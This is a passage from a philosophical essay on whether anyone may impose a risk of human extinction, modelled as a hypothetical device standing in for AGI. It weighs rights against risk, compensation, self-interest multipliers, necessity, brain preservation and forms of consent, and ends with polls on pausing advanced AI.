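| Any risk | Infringes it | Infringes it | Infringes it |
| A probability above 1 in 500,000 | No infringement | No infringement | No infringement |
| A high normic risk | No infringement | Infringes it | Infringes it |

Smith tentatively suggests that normality matters because it affects responsibility. If making toast kills a neighbour, the bad wiring partly explains the death, so the cook is not fully responsible. But a player whose bullet kills the sleeper is fully responsible, however many revolvers he chose from.

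His account also covers the river case. If someone downstream could be harmed without the harm needing a special explanation, then the same is true of at least one particular person, so a high normic risk to the group is always a high normic risk to some member of it. If everyone downstream is in the same position, dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million rights, compared with one for the pond.

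But suppose fences and fines keep people away from the river. Anyone who drinks from it must have climbed a fence, which needs explaining, so dumping the chemical there may not infringe anyone's right. If the population is large enough, the chance that someone climbs over and is poisoned could still be 63%. Smith accepts that anyone who still thinks the river case is worse must appeal to something other than individual rights. The obvious candidate is the expected number of victims, which seems to matter a great deal when the whole world is at risk.

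Smith's account distinguishes between two devices with the same probability of killing everyone. A device with an internal lottery infringes 8 billion rights at any probability above zero, while one that kills only if several well-tested safeguards fail together may infringe none. For a powerful AI, it would matter whether a catastrophe would need a special explanation, as the joint failure of those safeguards would. People who expect the safeguards on such systems to work would say that it would, but people who expect the systems to turn out dangerous by default would disagree. A new definition of risk cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how the technology behaves.

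### Paying for the risk

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, David McCarthy escapes paralysis in another way, by keeping the right against every risk but denying premise 4. Suppose you suddenly fall ill, only someone else's drug can save you, and there is no time to ask. As Smith recounts the example, taking the drug infringes the owner's right but is permissible. Imposing a risk can likewise be permissible if the reasons for it sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person at risk. McCarthy adds that someone who imposes a risk has a duty, at least in some cases, to compensate anyone harmed as a result.

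The toast example is also a problem for the view that a good enough reason can override a right against risk. Wanting toast is a poor reason to override anyone's rights, and if it is good enough, rights against risk must count for very little.

A duty to pay might restore some of their weight, but it is hard to say when payment should be due. If every imposed risk calls for payment, people are paralysed again, because nobody could trace and pay everyone they slightly endanger each day. This is so even when the sums are tiny. The American valuations of life that Jones used imply about $10 million for each death avoided, so a one-in-a-billion risk from toast would cost the cook one cent per neighbour. If payment is due only when harm occurs, people can go about their lives, but a sleeper who escapes harm gets nothing for the danger he was in. That is like offering to pay for a lottery ticket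 only if it wins. And a promise to pay for any injuries would not make it acceptable to play roulette on him.

A driver who kills a pedestrian cannot compensate the dead man, but she or her insurer can support his children, and the prospect of having to pay gives drivers a reason to be careful. If the device fails, nobody can pay or be paid, because it kills the victims' children, the insurer's staff, the judges and the user along with the victims. The user can therefore expect to pay nothing for deaths, whether the risk is one in a million or 90%, so a duty to compensate gives her no reason to reduce the risk.

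She could instead pay people in advance. At the same American valuation, a 1% risk would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for 8 billion people, which is several times what the world produces in a year. A one-in-a-million risk would cost $10 per person, or $80 billion in total, which a very large company might be able to raise.

She could also promise to compensate the strangers if the device works. About 148 extra days of life for each stranger would offset the 146 days he loses in expectation from a 1% risk. The strangers would then share in the gain, which would bring the bet closer to what Hansson calls a fair exchange of risks. But even full compensation would not replace their consent, just as leaving your car's market price on your doorstep would not give someone your permission to take it.

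### If we may drive, may we risk everything?

Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the paralysis problem against opponents of risky AI. He favours developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) even at a substantial risk of human extinction, and he thinks people who base their ethics on duties would find it hard to oppose this without hypocrisy. He argues that AGI might or might not kill people, and that people also put others at risk when they drive to work or pass on the flu. An objector might reply that the risk from AGI is much larger, but Decker thinks anyone who starts arguing about how large the risk is has conceded to consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

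The charge of hypocrisy is the weakest part of Decker's argument, since an argument against AGI could be sound even if a hypocrite made it. The rest of Decker's argument is stronger. A duty never to endanger others would forbid driving, so a duty that permits driving needs some way to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Thresholds and compensation both have serious problems, which leaves comparing the danger with the benefit, as consequentialists already do. The possible benefit of AGI is far greater than that of a trip to work. Some critics of rights-based legal theories have similarly argued that these theories' standards for useful but risky activities are effectively cost-benefit analysis.

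This argument is wrong because it implies that people who drive can't object to someone playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person, since both activities raise another person's chance of death. Drivers can obviously object, so a person who accepts some risks to others does not have to accept all of them.

Using numbers to judge a risk does not make someone a consequentialist. Even the duty to drive carefully depends on probabilities, because driving is dangerous to the extent that it is likely to hurt someone. Two people can also agree on all the numbers and still disagree about what is permissible, as they might over a device built for private gain that adds to total life-years but endangers billions of people who gain nothing.

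On Steigleder's rights-based view, people violate a person's rights if they put her at risk of a harm that matters and lack a good enough reason, but she and they also have a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. A general ban on some activities would restrict people's freedom too much, while a general permission for others would do too much damage to people's well-being. Driving and going outdoors plausibly belong to the first group, and playing Russian roulette on sleeping people to the second. A ban on devices that might kill everyone would barely affect ordinary life, though it would deny people any benefits the devices might bring.

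The risks also differ enormously in size. Suppose a car trip has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone else, which is a high estimate for a short trip by a careful driver. A device with a 1% chance of killing everyone carries 80 million expected deaths, the same as 80 trillion such trips. A person who made two trips a day would need about 110 billion years to impose that much risk. Even if the device had only a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, it would be equivalent to 8 billion trips, or one for every person alive. Decker also mentions that someone playing outside might catch a disease that wipes out humanity. This is possible, but the chance is minute, and it would take a long series of unusual events.

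Permission to drive also depends on taking precautions. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Thomas Rowe describes a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian without his noticing. He writes that she wrongs the pedestrian on a number of plausible accounts. Driving is generally permissible, but she could have stayed sober or taken a taxi. Similarly, someone who knows she has the flu can stay at home. The general permission to drive therefore does not help justify a developer's decision to skip available precautions.

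For AI, one precaution is to wait while safety research continues. In Bostrom's worked example, waiting about 9.4 years cuts the risk from 50% to 18.6%, which prevents some 2.5 billion expected deaths. Some 580 million people would die of ordinary causes during the wait, but even if launching immediately would have saved all of them, skipping the wait would be hard to defend on these numbers. A developer who took every useful precaution would still answer only part of the objection, since an 18.6% risk means about 1.5 billion expected deaths.

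Decker is right that it isn't enough to observe that AGI puts other people's lives at risk. Someone who objects on grounds of duty has to say what would justify imposing such a risk. Amusement or a minor convenience would not. But the device user can say that she will die within a few decades without the device, which is a far better reason than any roulette player has.

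## How much weight a person may give to her own life

Most people don't think morality requires anyone to be impartial about her own survival. A woman may keep both kidneys while strangers who need one die, and she doesn't have to throw herself on a grenade to save two strangers. The user of the private-gain device could claim the same freedom. Like nearly everyone, she cares more about her own life than about a stranger's.

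### The multiplier

Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) gives a prominent account of this freedom. Consequentialism requires each person to do whatever has the best results overall, counting her own interests the same as anyone else's. Scheffler thinks this overlooks that people care far more about their own lives and projects than an impartial observer would. He proposes a "prerogative" that lets each person give her own interests M times as much weight as anybody else's. She may do what she prefers unless an alternative would be better overall and would spare other people a loss more than M times as large as the loss she would bear by choosing it. She may also always do what is best overall, even if that means a sacrifice she isn't required to make.

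For the private-gain device, the condition is

M × her gain ≥ expected loss to others

If we count lives, she gains one and the others lose p × 8 billion on average, where p is the risk that the technology kills everyone. At a 1% risk, that is 80 million expected deaths, so she would have to value her own life as much as 80 million others to justify the gamble. If she values it as much as 1,000 others (M = 1,000), the highest risk she could justify is 1,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 8 million. If she considered only herself, she would accept a risk of up to 97%.

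Counting years of life is more generous to her, because her extra 1,360 years equal the remaining lives of 34 strangers.

| M | Highest permitted risk, counting lives | Highest permitted risk, counting years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 240 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 240,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 240 |
| 80 million | 1% | 25% |

Scheffler gives no value for M and calls mathematical precision here artificial. But an example in Shelly Kagan's *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* suggests a rough figure. Kagan observes that most of us think we need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If a life is worth $10 million, as the American valuations imply, then M must be at least 1,000. An M of 1,000 also means that a person need not die to save 1,000 strangers. Some people find that demanding enough, while others find it too lenient. An M of 80 million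 would permit her to let 80 million people die, nearly the population of Germany, rather than give up her own life.

Kagan doubts that Scheffler has justified the permission to give one's own life extra weight. The fact that people favour themselves doesn't show that they are permitted to, and arguing from how people naturally behave would quickly lead to egoism. He suggests that a better argument might start from the value of commitments and close relationships, which would be hard to sustain if everyone always had to be impartial. That would be a good reason to leave people room to live their own lives, but it gives little support for letting one person endanger everyone else's life and relationships.

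A fixed multiplier also sets no upper limit on the loss a person may impose. The permitted loss grows in proportion to her gain, so she could impose about 700 times as much risk for a device that offered a million years as for one that offered 1,400. Tim Mulgan's *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) raises a different objection to Scheffler and proposes a prerogative in which costs and reasons do not rise in proportion. Such a prerogative could at least prevent a larger gain from automatically justifying a larger risk.

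### Letting people die and killing them

Kagan's main objection is that the multiplier applies regardless of who causes the loss. If M is large enough to let a person keep $10,000 while a stranger dies, it is also large enough to let him kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. An M of 1,000 would let a person kill 1,000 people to save herself, which is monstrous, although 1,000 is at least arguable as a limit on what she must sacrifice. The objection applies directly to the device user, because she creates the danger herself.

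In an essay he added to the revised edition of his book, Scheffler replies that people usually harm themselves much more by killing than by keeping their money. A murderer risks prison, disgrace, self-loathing and a damaged capacity for love, so the $10,000 is worth far less to him than it seems. This reply applies much less well to the device, because if it works, nobody need ever find out, and if it fails, nobody is left to punish her and she is not alive to feel guilty.

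Scheffler also points out that a general practice of killing for gain would be catastrophic, while a general practice of not giving away large sums is merely bad. This point applies better to the device, since many people using one would be much more dangerous than a single person using one. But he admits that the multiplier applies to acts one at a time, and no single act has all the consequences of the general practice.

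Finally, he suggests a "no-harm" version of the prerogative, under which people may favour themselves but may not harm others in doing so unless the harmful act has the best available results overall. He notes that rules against harming are easier to teach and obey than duties to prevent harm, and that they fit ordinary ideas of responsibility. He thinks this argument has considerable force but does not claim it settles the matter.

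Even firm opponents of risky AI accept some harm to bystanders when the benefits are wide enough. *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, approves of London's use of coal to industrialise, although the smoke gave people lung cancer, because industry raised everyone's living standards. A person who uses the private-gain device can't justify the harm this way, because only she benefits.

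The no-harm version still needs a rule for risks, because a rule against actual harm would not cover a device that turns out to work. Forbidding every risk of harm would bring back the paralysis problem, so we could let her impose a risk only when the expected deaths are no greater than the number of lives saved, counting her own life once. M would then be 1 for the dangers she creates, however high it is for the sacrifices she declines to make.

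### The patient who speeds to hospital

Suppose a woman is bleeding to death and has to drive herself to hospital. She will live only if she speeds, which carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the one pedestrian on the road. Most people would excuse her. Suppose instead that a man is trapped on the only road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by running him over. Hardly anyone would say she may do that, even though one person dies either way.

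So a person may sometimes risk a bystander's life to save her own, even when she may not kill him to do so. The device user also only risks lives, but this similarity may not help her, because the speeding patient can justify her drive without putting a multiplier on her own life. The drive saves one life and causes a thousandth of an expected death, so it is best overall even if her life counts for no more than the pedestrian's.

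The case of the trapped man suggests that even an M of 1 is too generous, since it would let her run him over. The limit for dangers she creates is between a thousandth of a death and one death for each life saved. People will disagree about where, but nobody needs a precise answer to judge the device. With a p of 1 in 8 million, it carries 1,000 expected deaths, a million times as many as the drive. It would need a p of 1 in 8 trillion to match the drive.

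Her best reply is that no one person bears the combined risk. At 1 in 8 million, each stranger faces far less danger than the pedestrian did, and a kind person might accept that risk for a dying woman's sake. The reply works only if small risks to many people don't add up, and the case of the toxic chemical in the river suggests that they do. If the risk is 1%, the reply fails either way, because each stranger then faces ten times the danger the pedestrian did.

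### Looking for a safer route

Someone who endangers others to save herself has to show necessity, meaning that she could not get the benefit in a safer way. The patient would lose this excuse if an ambulance were waiting outside her door. Her gain from the device is also measured against her best safer option, and may be much smaller than if it were measured against doing nothing. Scheffler's test likewise takes safer options into account, since it compares an act with every alternative.

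Waiting is one safer option if the risk is falling, but it suits a healthy 30-year-old much better than someone with two years to live, who will probably die before it does her any good. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest brain preservation for her. Technicians use chemicals and cold to keep the structure of a dying person's brain intact until medicine can revive her and restore her health. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some people privately admit they would risk everyone's life for a small chance at their own immortality. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "mustache-twirling villainy" and tell these people to sign up for preservation because it offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence would.

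Whether preservation is the better bet depends on the risk, p. Let s be the chance that preservation gives a person the same 1,400 years after she dies. Without the device, she can then expect 40 + 1,400s years, which is better than using the device only if s is above about 97% minus p. If p is 95%, s only has to exceed about 2%. If p is 1%, s has to exceed about 96%. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would very probably kill everyone if companies built it now, so their advice makes sense given their own estimate, but it would not persuade a selfish person who thought the risk was 1%.

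Nobody has revived a preserved person or read a memory from a preserved brain. In surveys by researchers who favour preservation, the median neuroscientist gave a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories, and doctors typically gave a 25% chance that anyone could ever revive such a patient. Both questions assume good preservation, which a person may not get if she dies suddenly and far from a laboratory. An organisation would also have to look after her brain for decades, and somebody would have to want to revive her. If revival meant building a digital mind from a scan, it might produce a copy of her while she stayed dead.

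Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore someone from an appropriately preserved brain. That is reasonable if the brain still contains what made her the person she was, but if the preservation procedure has destroyed it, even a more intelligent AI may not be able to restore her.

Suppose s, the chance that preservation works, is 25%. She can then expect 390 years without the device, compared with 1,386 if she uses it at a 1% risk. Preservation removes about a quarter of her reason to use it. She also loses less by waiting, because she might still benefit if she dies during the wait. If we add this 25% chance to Bostrom's worked timing example, the wait that is best for her alone grows from 9.4 years to about 12.4, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 13.5%, which means about 400 million fewer expected deaths.

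Ordinary medicine may help too. Yudkowsky and Soares mention gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI tools that speed up research without approaching superintelligence. *Focusing on longevity research as a way to avoid the AI* starts by observing that the people building advanced AI don't want to die either. Even ten more years of healthy life, rather than 1,400, would be useful to them, because they would also have ten more years to make AI safer.

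Each of these routes is worse for the user than a device that works, but an alternative can defeat a claim of necessity without being as good for her. If driving more slowly would leave the bleeding woman with a permanent limp but spare a pedestrian from serious danger, she should probably drive slowly. The device user would give up far more than the woman with the limp, nearly 1,000 expected years of life, but she would spare others 80 million expected deaths.

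### Survival, profit and glory

The same device, with the same 1% risk, is equally dangerous to strangers whether the person using it is a dying woman, an investor whom it would make the richest person alive, or a scientist who wants everyone to remember his name. A good motive can't reduce the danger, but it can give the user a better reason for imposing it.

Kagan discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel that helps explain why. If Nagel has a bad headache, everyone has a reason to want it to stop. If he badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, he has a reason to practise, but other people have little reason to care whether he does. Kagan finds this distinction easy to believe but thinks Nagel never explains it. If the distinction is sound, a stranger can see the dying woman's life as worth saving, even at some small risk to himself, because survival is like relief from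 the headache. The scientist's fame is more like Nagel's success as a pianist, and gives the stranger almost no reason to accept any risk.

*Two Departures from Consequentialism* (Bennett 1989) points out that Scheffler's prerogative covers everything a person naturally wants, including somebody else's welfare, so it does not set survival apart from other gains. A scientist who would gladly die for fame could then weigh his fame as heavily as the woman weighs her life. That seems wrong, and it is a reason not to measure a person's gain only by how much she wants it. Bennett's point also means that a selfless motive does not guarantee safety, since a father who switches on the device for his daughter's sake endangers strangers just as much as a man who does it for himself.

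Even by the gambler's own standards, money justifies less risk than survival does. With a γ of 2, Jones's model justified at most a 7.1% risk in exchange for unlimited consumption, so unlimited consumption is worth about 8% of a life. With an M of 1,000, the investor's limit would be about 1 in 100 million, compared with 1 in 8 million for the dying woman. A 1% risk is far above both limits.

A developer who wants profit may still talk about saving lives because it sounds better, so his conduct is better evidence of his motive than what he says. Someone who mainly wanted to survive would wait whenever waiting raised his life expectancy, pay for safety work, and look into preservation. A developer who does none of this is probably driven by something other than survival, though his device would be no safer if he were sincere.

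### Forum writers on the selfish gamble

Writers on online forums have discussed these motives more openly than most academic philosophers. One describes a 55-year-old who can activate AGI today with a 50% risk of extinction or wait 70 years, when the risk will be 1%. She would be 125 by then, so the later launch would not benefit her. Activating it today may make sense selfishly, because it gives her an even chance of living for millennia instead of perhaps 15 to 50 more years. The writer calls the same choice abhorrent once future generations are considered, and concludes that the institutions developing AGI should be required to take future generations' interests into account.

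The example leaves out the years in between. Suppose she has 30 years left and the risk falls steadily from 50% to 1% over the 70 years. By Bostrom's formula, she does best for herself by waiting about five and a half years, until the risk is 37%. That is still appalling for everyone else, but even a purely selfish 55-year-old should not take the 50% risk today. Being that age doesn't necessarily make people want to take it, either. Häggström was 58 when he answered Bostrom's paper, and he called accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He thought an AI catastrophe might kill him before he reached 65.

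*Prudential implications of the most important century* argues that a few added years of life are immensely valuable to a person if they improve her chance of being alive when immortality arrives. That gives her a reason to exercise and see a doctor, which endangers nobody. But the paper also raises the possibility that people avoid the subject for fear of encouraging an ageing billionaire to speed up AGI to escape death. The fear is reasonable, because a billionaire is as close to death as anyone else his age but can affect the pace of AI much more than most people can.

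*Mourning a life without AI* is written by someone who expects, on average, to live for billions of years, because AI might create a utopia. The writer would still feel very scared by a button with a 60% chance of killing them and a 15% chance of leading to that utopia. That fear doesn't prove that pressing the button would be a mistake, but someone who hesitates to press it for herself can hardly assume that 8 billion strangers would want her to press it for them.

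Another forum writer defends accelerating AI if developers take adequate safety measures. The writer cares about particular people as well as about everyone, and isn't convinced by the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. The writer's main argument is that faster progress would clearly help people now alive, while the long-term case for delay is uncertain. This is a serious argument when the gain is shared, but it doesn't support using the private-gain device, because a person who treats causing and allowing harm alike still has to count the 80 million expected deaths.

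*Saying the quiet part out loud* examines the most cautious version of the selfish wish, which is that AGI should arrive at the last possible moment that still saves the speaker and the people close to her. The author professes to be confused by this wish and wrote the post partly to work out what to think of it. The wish comes close to meeting the necessity condition, because the speaker accepts all the delay that her own survival allows. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and she knows she has exactly 40 years left, she would wait until the risk was about 0.7%, far below the 18.6% that maximises her expected lifespan. If she also wants to save a father with ten years left, she can wait only until the risk is about 17%. Even if she waited the full 40 years, the expected death toll from the launch would be about 59 million.

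## Consent, and what can stand in for it

Even the most patient of these gamblers would be deciding for everyone else. If the other 8 billion people agreed to the gamble, most of the objections raised so far would disappear, because people can usually consent to acts that would otherwise wrong them. The philosopher Douglas MacLean (2012), in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, writes that consent distinguishes life-saving surgery from "felonious assault with a deadly weapon".

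Medicine has the most developed rules about consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011), informed consent came to dominate clinical practice during the 20th century, replacing an ethos in which patients trusted that the doctor knew best. In research, revulsion at abuses strengthened the requirement. Under the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential".

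### What valid consent requires

A person's consent is valid only if she is competent to decide, has the relevant information, is free from pressure and has a real option to refuse. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that competence and voluntariness aren't enough unless she also understands what she is authorising. Brownsword (2007) adds that she must signal her choice clearly and that her permission must cover the act in question. For example, a patient's consent to having her appendix removed doesn't permit the surgeon to remove a kidney.

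Most adults are competent to decide about the device, but telling them the odds would be harder if it were a real technology. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at between 60% and 80%, some respondents thought it was low, and others said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

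People can consent to a risk without knowing the odds. The first volunteers to take a new drug can't know how dangerous it is, but they can agree to take it if the researchers admit that they don't know either. A developer who hid bad test results, or presented a guess as a measurement, would not have valid consent even if everyone said yes.

Consent given under pressure is harder to judge. Suppose a company tells the public that if they don't approve its launch, a less careful rival will launch instead. If that is true and the company has no influence over the rival, people can still consent, just as a patient can consent to surgery because her disease will otherwise kill her. But if several companies each say this about the others, they are creating the pressure together, and consent they obtain that way is worth much less.

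The permission must also cover everything the developer goes on to do. Häggström points out that if each new AI model carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases. The chance of survival would fall below half at the 35th. Someone who accepted the risk of one release would therefore have agreed to far less risk than she ended up facing.

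A developer could in principle meet all these conditions. The device fails the last one, a real option to refuse, because nobody can move out of its range.

### The patient who says no

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. But a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient against her will, even if the operation would greatly lengthen her expected life. The surgeon may argue with her, but must accept her refusal even if her only reason is that she hates hospitals.

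In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom accepted that the patient presumably makes the final decision. He said that one could still analyse the trade-offs to help her choose, and that one could study the effects of a launch without saying who ought to decide on it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but if the decision is the patient's, the surgery comparison can't justify a developer launching without asking. At a 1% risk of death, the shared-gain device would give a stranger 1,346 more years in expectation, but he could still refuse an operation that offered the same risk and benefit.

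A patient who refuses surgery doesn't stop anyone else from having it, so the comparison also leaves out the harm that one person's refusal can do to others. Suppose ten heart patients share a sealed ward, and the only treatment is a gas that fills the whole room. It has a nine in ten chance of curing everybody and a one in ten chance of killing everybody. Nine of the patients want it and the tenth refuses. If the staff can move her to another room, they must do that before releasing the gas. If they can't, respecting her refusal means leaving the other nine to die of heart disease.

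Some people would say that the staff still may not expose her to the gas, and others that one patient can't condemn nine by refusing. The ordinary right to refuse surgery shows that the benefit to her is not enough to make exposing her permissible, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because it is only a right to decide for oneself. The device puts everyone on Earth in the same position as the patients.

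*Risk and Consent* (MacLean 1982) is about decisions of this kind, which an authority has to make for many people at once. MacLean thinks consent offers the best hope of justifying them, and he expects little from attempts to derive an acceptable level of safety from justice, rights or efficiency. But very large numbers of people can't all be asked for their actual consent, so he describes three models of indirect consent. Each could justify more than the one before but is also more controversial.

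MacLean returned to the problem in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis* (1986), where his discussion draws partly on Samuel Scheffler's 1985 paper *The Role of Consent in the Legitimation of Risky Activity*. His example is a regulatory agency that sets acceptable levels of risk. Elected legislators created most such agencies but didn't give them unlimited authority, so an agency can't justify a particular danger just by pointing out that voters chose the legislators. A developer who points out that no law forbids a launch has an even weaker case, because the legislators may never have considered it.

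### Does using the technology count as agreeing?

People sometimes consent without saying so. Someone who orders a meal in a restaurant agrees to pay for it. John Locke thought a person tacitly consents to a government merely by travelling on its roads. David Hume replied that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, even though he would drown if he jumped into the sea to leave.

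An AI company could similarly argue that people who use its products accept the risks of developing them. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports on a Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025. Of these, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Many people therefore probably use a technology they think may well kill them.

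People's use of chatbots would be evidence of consent if they could escape the danger by no longer using them. A spectator who walks past a warning sign to stand beside a racetrack accepts some risk from flying debris, because he could have stayed at home. But someone who cancels her chatbot subscription faces the same risk of extinction as before. A user can therefore consistently think that the companies should stop and still let a chatbot draft her emails.

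The scope of the permission also matters. A passenger who gets into a taxi agrees to the ordinary dangers of driving, but not to jumping a rising bridge. Asking a chatbot for a recipe is even further from authorising a superintelligent successor, and no company tells its customers that using its chatbot gives that permission. The argument doesn't apply to the private-gain device at all, since the strangers receive no benefit whose acceptance could count as agreement.

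### What a rational person would accept

A paramedic treats an unconscious woman without asking because she would almost certainly agree if she could. Someone might defend the shared-gain device in the same way. Nobody can ask 8 billion people for consent, but at a 1% risk the device enormously increases an average person's expected life, so any rational person would agree to it.

Under this test, a self-interested stranger would refuse the private-gain device unless the user paid him enough, because his break-even risk is zero. The device's defenders therefore can't appeal to what rational people would accept in their own interests.

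Whether a rational person would accept the shared-gain device depends on what she wants. At a 40% risk, someone who values all her years equally would accept, because her break-even risk is 97%. Someone who discounts distant years at 3% and also gets less from each extra year would refuse, because her break-even risk is 35%. Neither is making a mistake. A person who holds the "full cup" view, that living far beyond 70 makes her no better off, might refuse even a 1% risk, and so might someone who cares more about humanity's survival than her own. Anyone who consults an imaginary rational person has to choose her preferences first, and that choice largely determines her answer.

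It also matters that the people at risk are awake. Once the unconscious woman wakes up, the paramedic has to ask her, and if she refuses treatment, he can't reply that a rational version of her would have accepted. Consent helps ensure that what happens to a person fits what she cares about, and a well-informed guess can partly do this too. But a guess can't give her the final say, as consent does.

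The political philosopher David Estlund has proposed a different notion, normative consent, under which we may treat someone as though she had agreed if it would be wrong for her to refuse. This doesn't rely on guessing what people would say. Estlund developed it for theories of political authority. Neil Manson, who examines its use for taking organs from the dead, calls theories that derive authority from presumed or hypothetical consent "notoriously problematic".

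To use normative consent for the device, we would have to show that refusing it is wrong. That may be possible at a risk of one in a billion. The shared-gain device would then carry eight expected deaths and prevent most of the roughly 62 million ordinary deaths that happen each year, so a healthy person who blocked it would need a very good reason. But in that case the number of lives saved justifies the launch. Calling this a kind of consent adds nothing to the justification and may give the false impression that people were asked.

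### Parents deciding for children

More than 2 billion of the people at risk are children, and most of them are too young to consent to anything so serious. Iltis (2015), in *Risk-Taking*, describes the usual rule in medicine, which is that when a person can't give consent, doctors and researchers need the informed permission of a legally authorised representative.

Someone deciding for another person has less freedom than someone deciding for herself. An adult may volunteer for a dangerous experiment purely to help others, but a parent may not enroll her child for that reason. Guidelines for medical research accordingly limit the net risk to people who can't consent, even if the results would greatly benefit others. No parent has the authority to accept the private-gain device on behalf of a child with 75 years left to live, who at a 1% risk would lose about 274 days in expectation and get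 nothing in return.

Parents could have the authority to accept the shared-gain device for their children, just as they can approve a risky operation that a child needs. But they also have a personal interest in the decision. We can use Bostrom's formula, with a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, to compare the launch dates that would suit three members of the same family.

| Years left to live | Best wait | Risk at launch |
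|---|---|---|
| Grandmother, 10 | 4 months | 48% |
| Mother, 40 | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| Child, 75 | 14.7 years | 10.6% |

The child's best wait is probably longer than the table's figure, because the formula assumes a constant death rate, which overstates how often children die. If the mother chooses the date that is best for her, she exposes her child to nearly twice the risk that would be best for the child. She may not notice, since she can sincerely say that the child also stands to gain centuries of life. A court would be wary of a guardian who stood to benefit so much from her own decision.

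Each parent can also consent only for her own children, so if one couple refuses, the developer is again in the position of the staff in the ward. Waiting for today's children to grow up wouldn't help, because there would be new children by then. Nobody can ask people who are not yet born, and they have no parents to consent for them.

### Häggström's majority

Häggström starts from the thought that it would be immoral for Sam Altman to risk Häggström's life without his informed consent. But he doesn't think the medical rule of informed consent can carry over unchanged to large engineering projects. He cites Hansson's argument that there are only two options. Either everyone has a veto, which in effect forbids any project that affects many people, or individuals can't opt out, in which case "informed consent" is the wrong name for what they have. Häggström thinks a universal veto would halt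 the technological progress that has created so much wealth.

In his 2025 paper, he therefore asks for collective consent from the population, through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. "At present, we have none of this," he writes. He would require this consent even if there were no catastrophe, because success would probably also wreak havoc in the labour market and transform the rest of society. He thinks that going ahead without clear democratic consent would be an injustice against everyone.

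Häggström sets a more definite standard in his 2026 reply to Bostrom, asking for "at the very least" the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He rejects unanimity because it would amount to a blanket prohibition, "which even I might say is a bit much". He also thinks the silence about consent in Bostrom's paper suggests a shockingly elitist mindset.

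He is right about unanimity. Even if only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals, and a developer could not prevent them by making the technology safer. But a majority might change its mind if the evidence of safety improved, so requiring majority consent gives developers a reason to make the technology safer and to prove it.

Häggström doesn't say how large a solid majority is or how anyone would count it. The United States, where the leading AI companies are, has about 4% of the world's people, so even a unanimous American vote would fall far short of a majority. Many other people live under governments that don't hold free elections. If he literally means a majority of the whole population, and only adults can consent, even a bare majority would take 71% of adults, because 2.4 billion of the world's 8 billion people are children.

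One objection is that a person can waive only her own rights. In the ward, nine votes for the gas don't amount to the tenth patient's consent. If two-thirds of the world voted for a device with a 1% risk, about 2.7 billion people would not have agreed to it, and they would account for about 27 million of the expected deaths.

A majority could approve a device that benefits only its own members, so a vote would not protect the minority. Suppose success would give 1,400 years of life to 51% of humanity and nothing to the rest. If everyone voted in their own interest, the majority would approve the device, although the other 3.9 billion people would each lose an expected 146 days of life for the majority's benefit.

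Häggström's defenders can answer that democracies impose deadly risks on dissenters all the time. Democracies set speed limits and license power stations, and some citizens who voted against these policies die because of them. When people have to share one outcome, somebody has to choose it. A vote at least gives each of them an equal say, which is a good reason to prefer it to a decision by one company's chief executive.

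But people who lose an ordinary vote can campaign to reverse it, and courts can protect their basic rights in the meantime. If the device fails, there will be no later elections. Majority support is therefore better seen as one requirement among several. A developer needs it to have any claim to be acting for humanity, but the minority can still insist that the risk be very low and that they share in the gain. Häggström can accept this, since he offers his majority as a minimum.

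### What people tell pollsters

No country has held the kind of vote Häggström wants, so polls are the closest substitute. The most relevant polls ask people to choose between AI's progress and its safety, instead of only asking whether they are worried.

In one such poll, the firm Public First questioned Americans online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Anthropic staff publicly warned about extinction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that 48% agreed with pausing development of more advanced AI systems because existing ones are advanced enough, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. It also reports that 43% would accept the United States falling behind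 other countries in AI if safety required it, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead.

Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported the bill, including majorities of both Republicans and Democrats, and 25% opposed it. Because the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, the result doesn't show how many people would support the ban alone.

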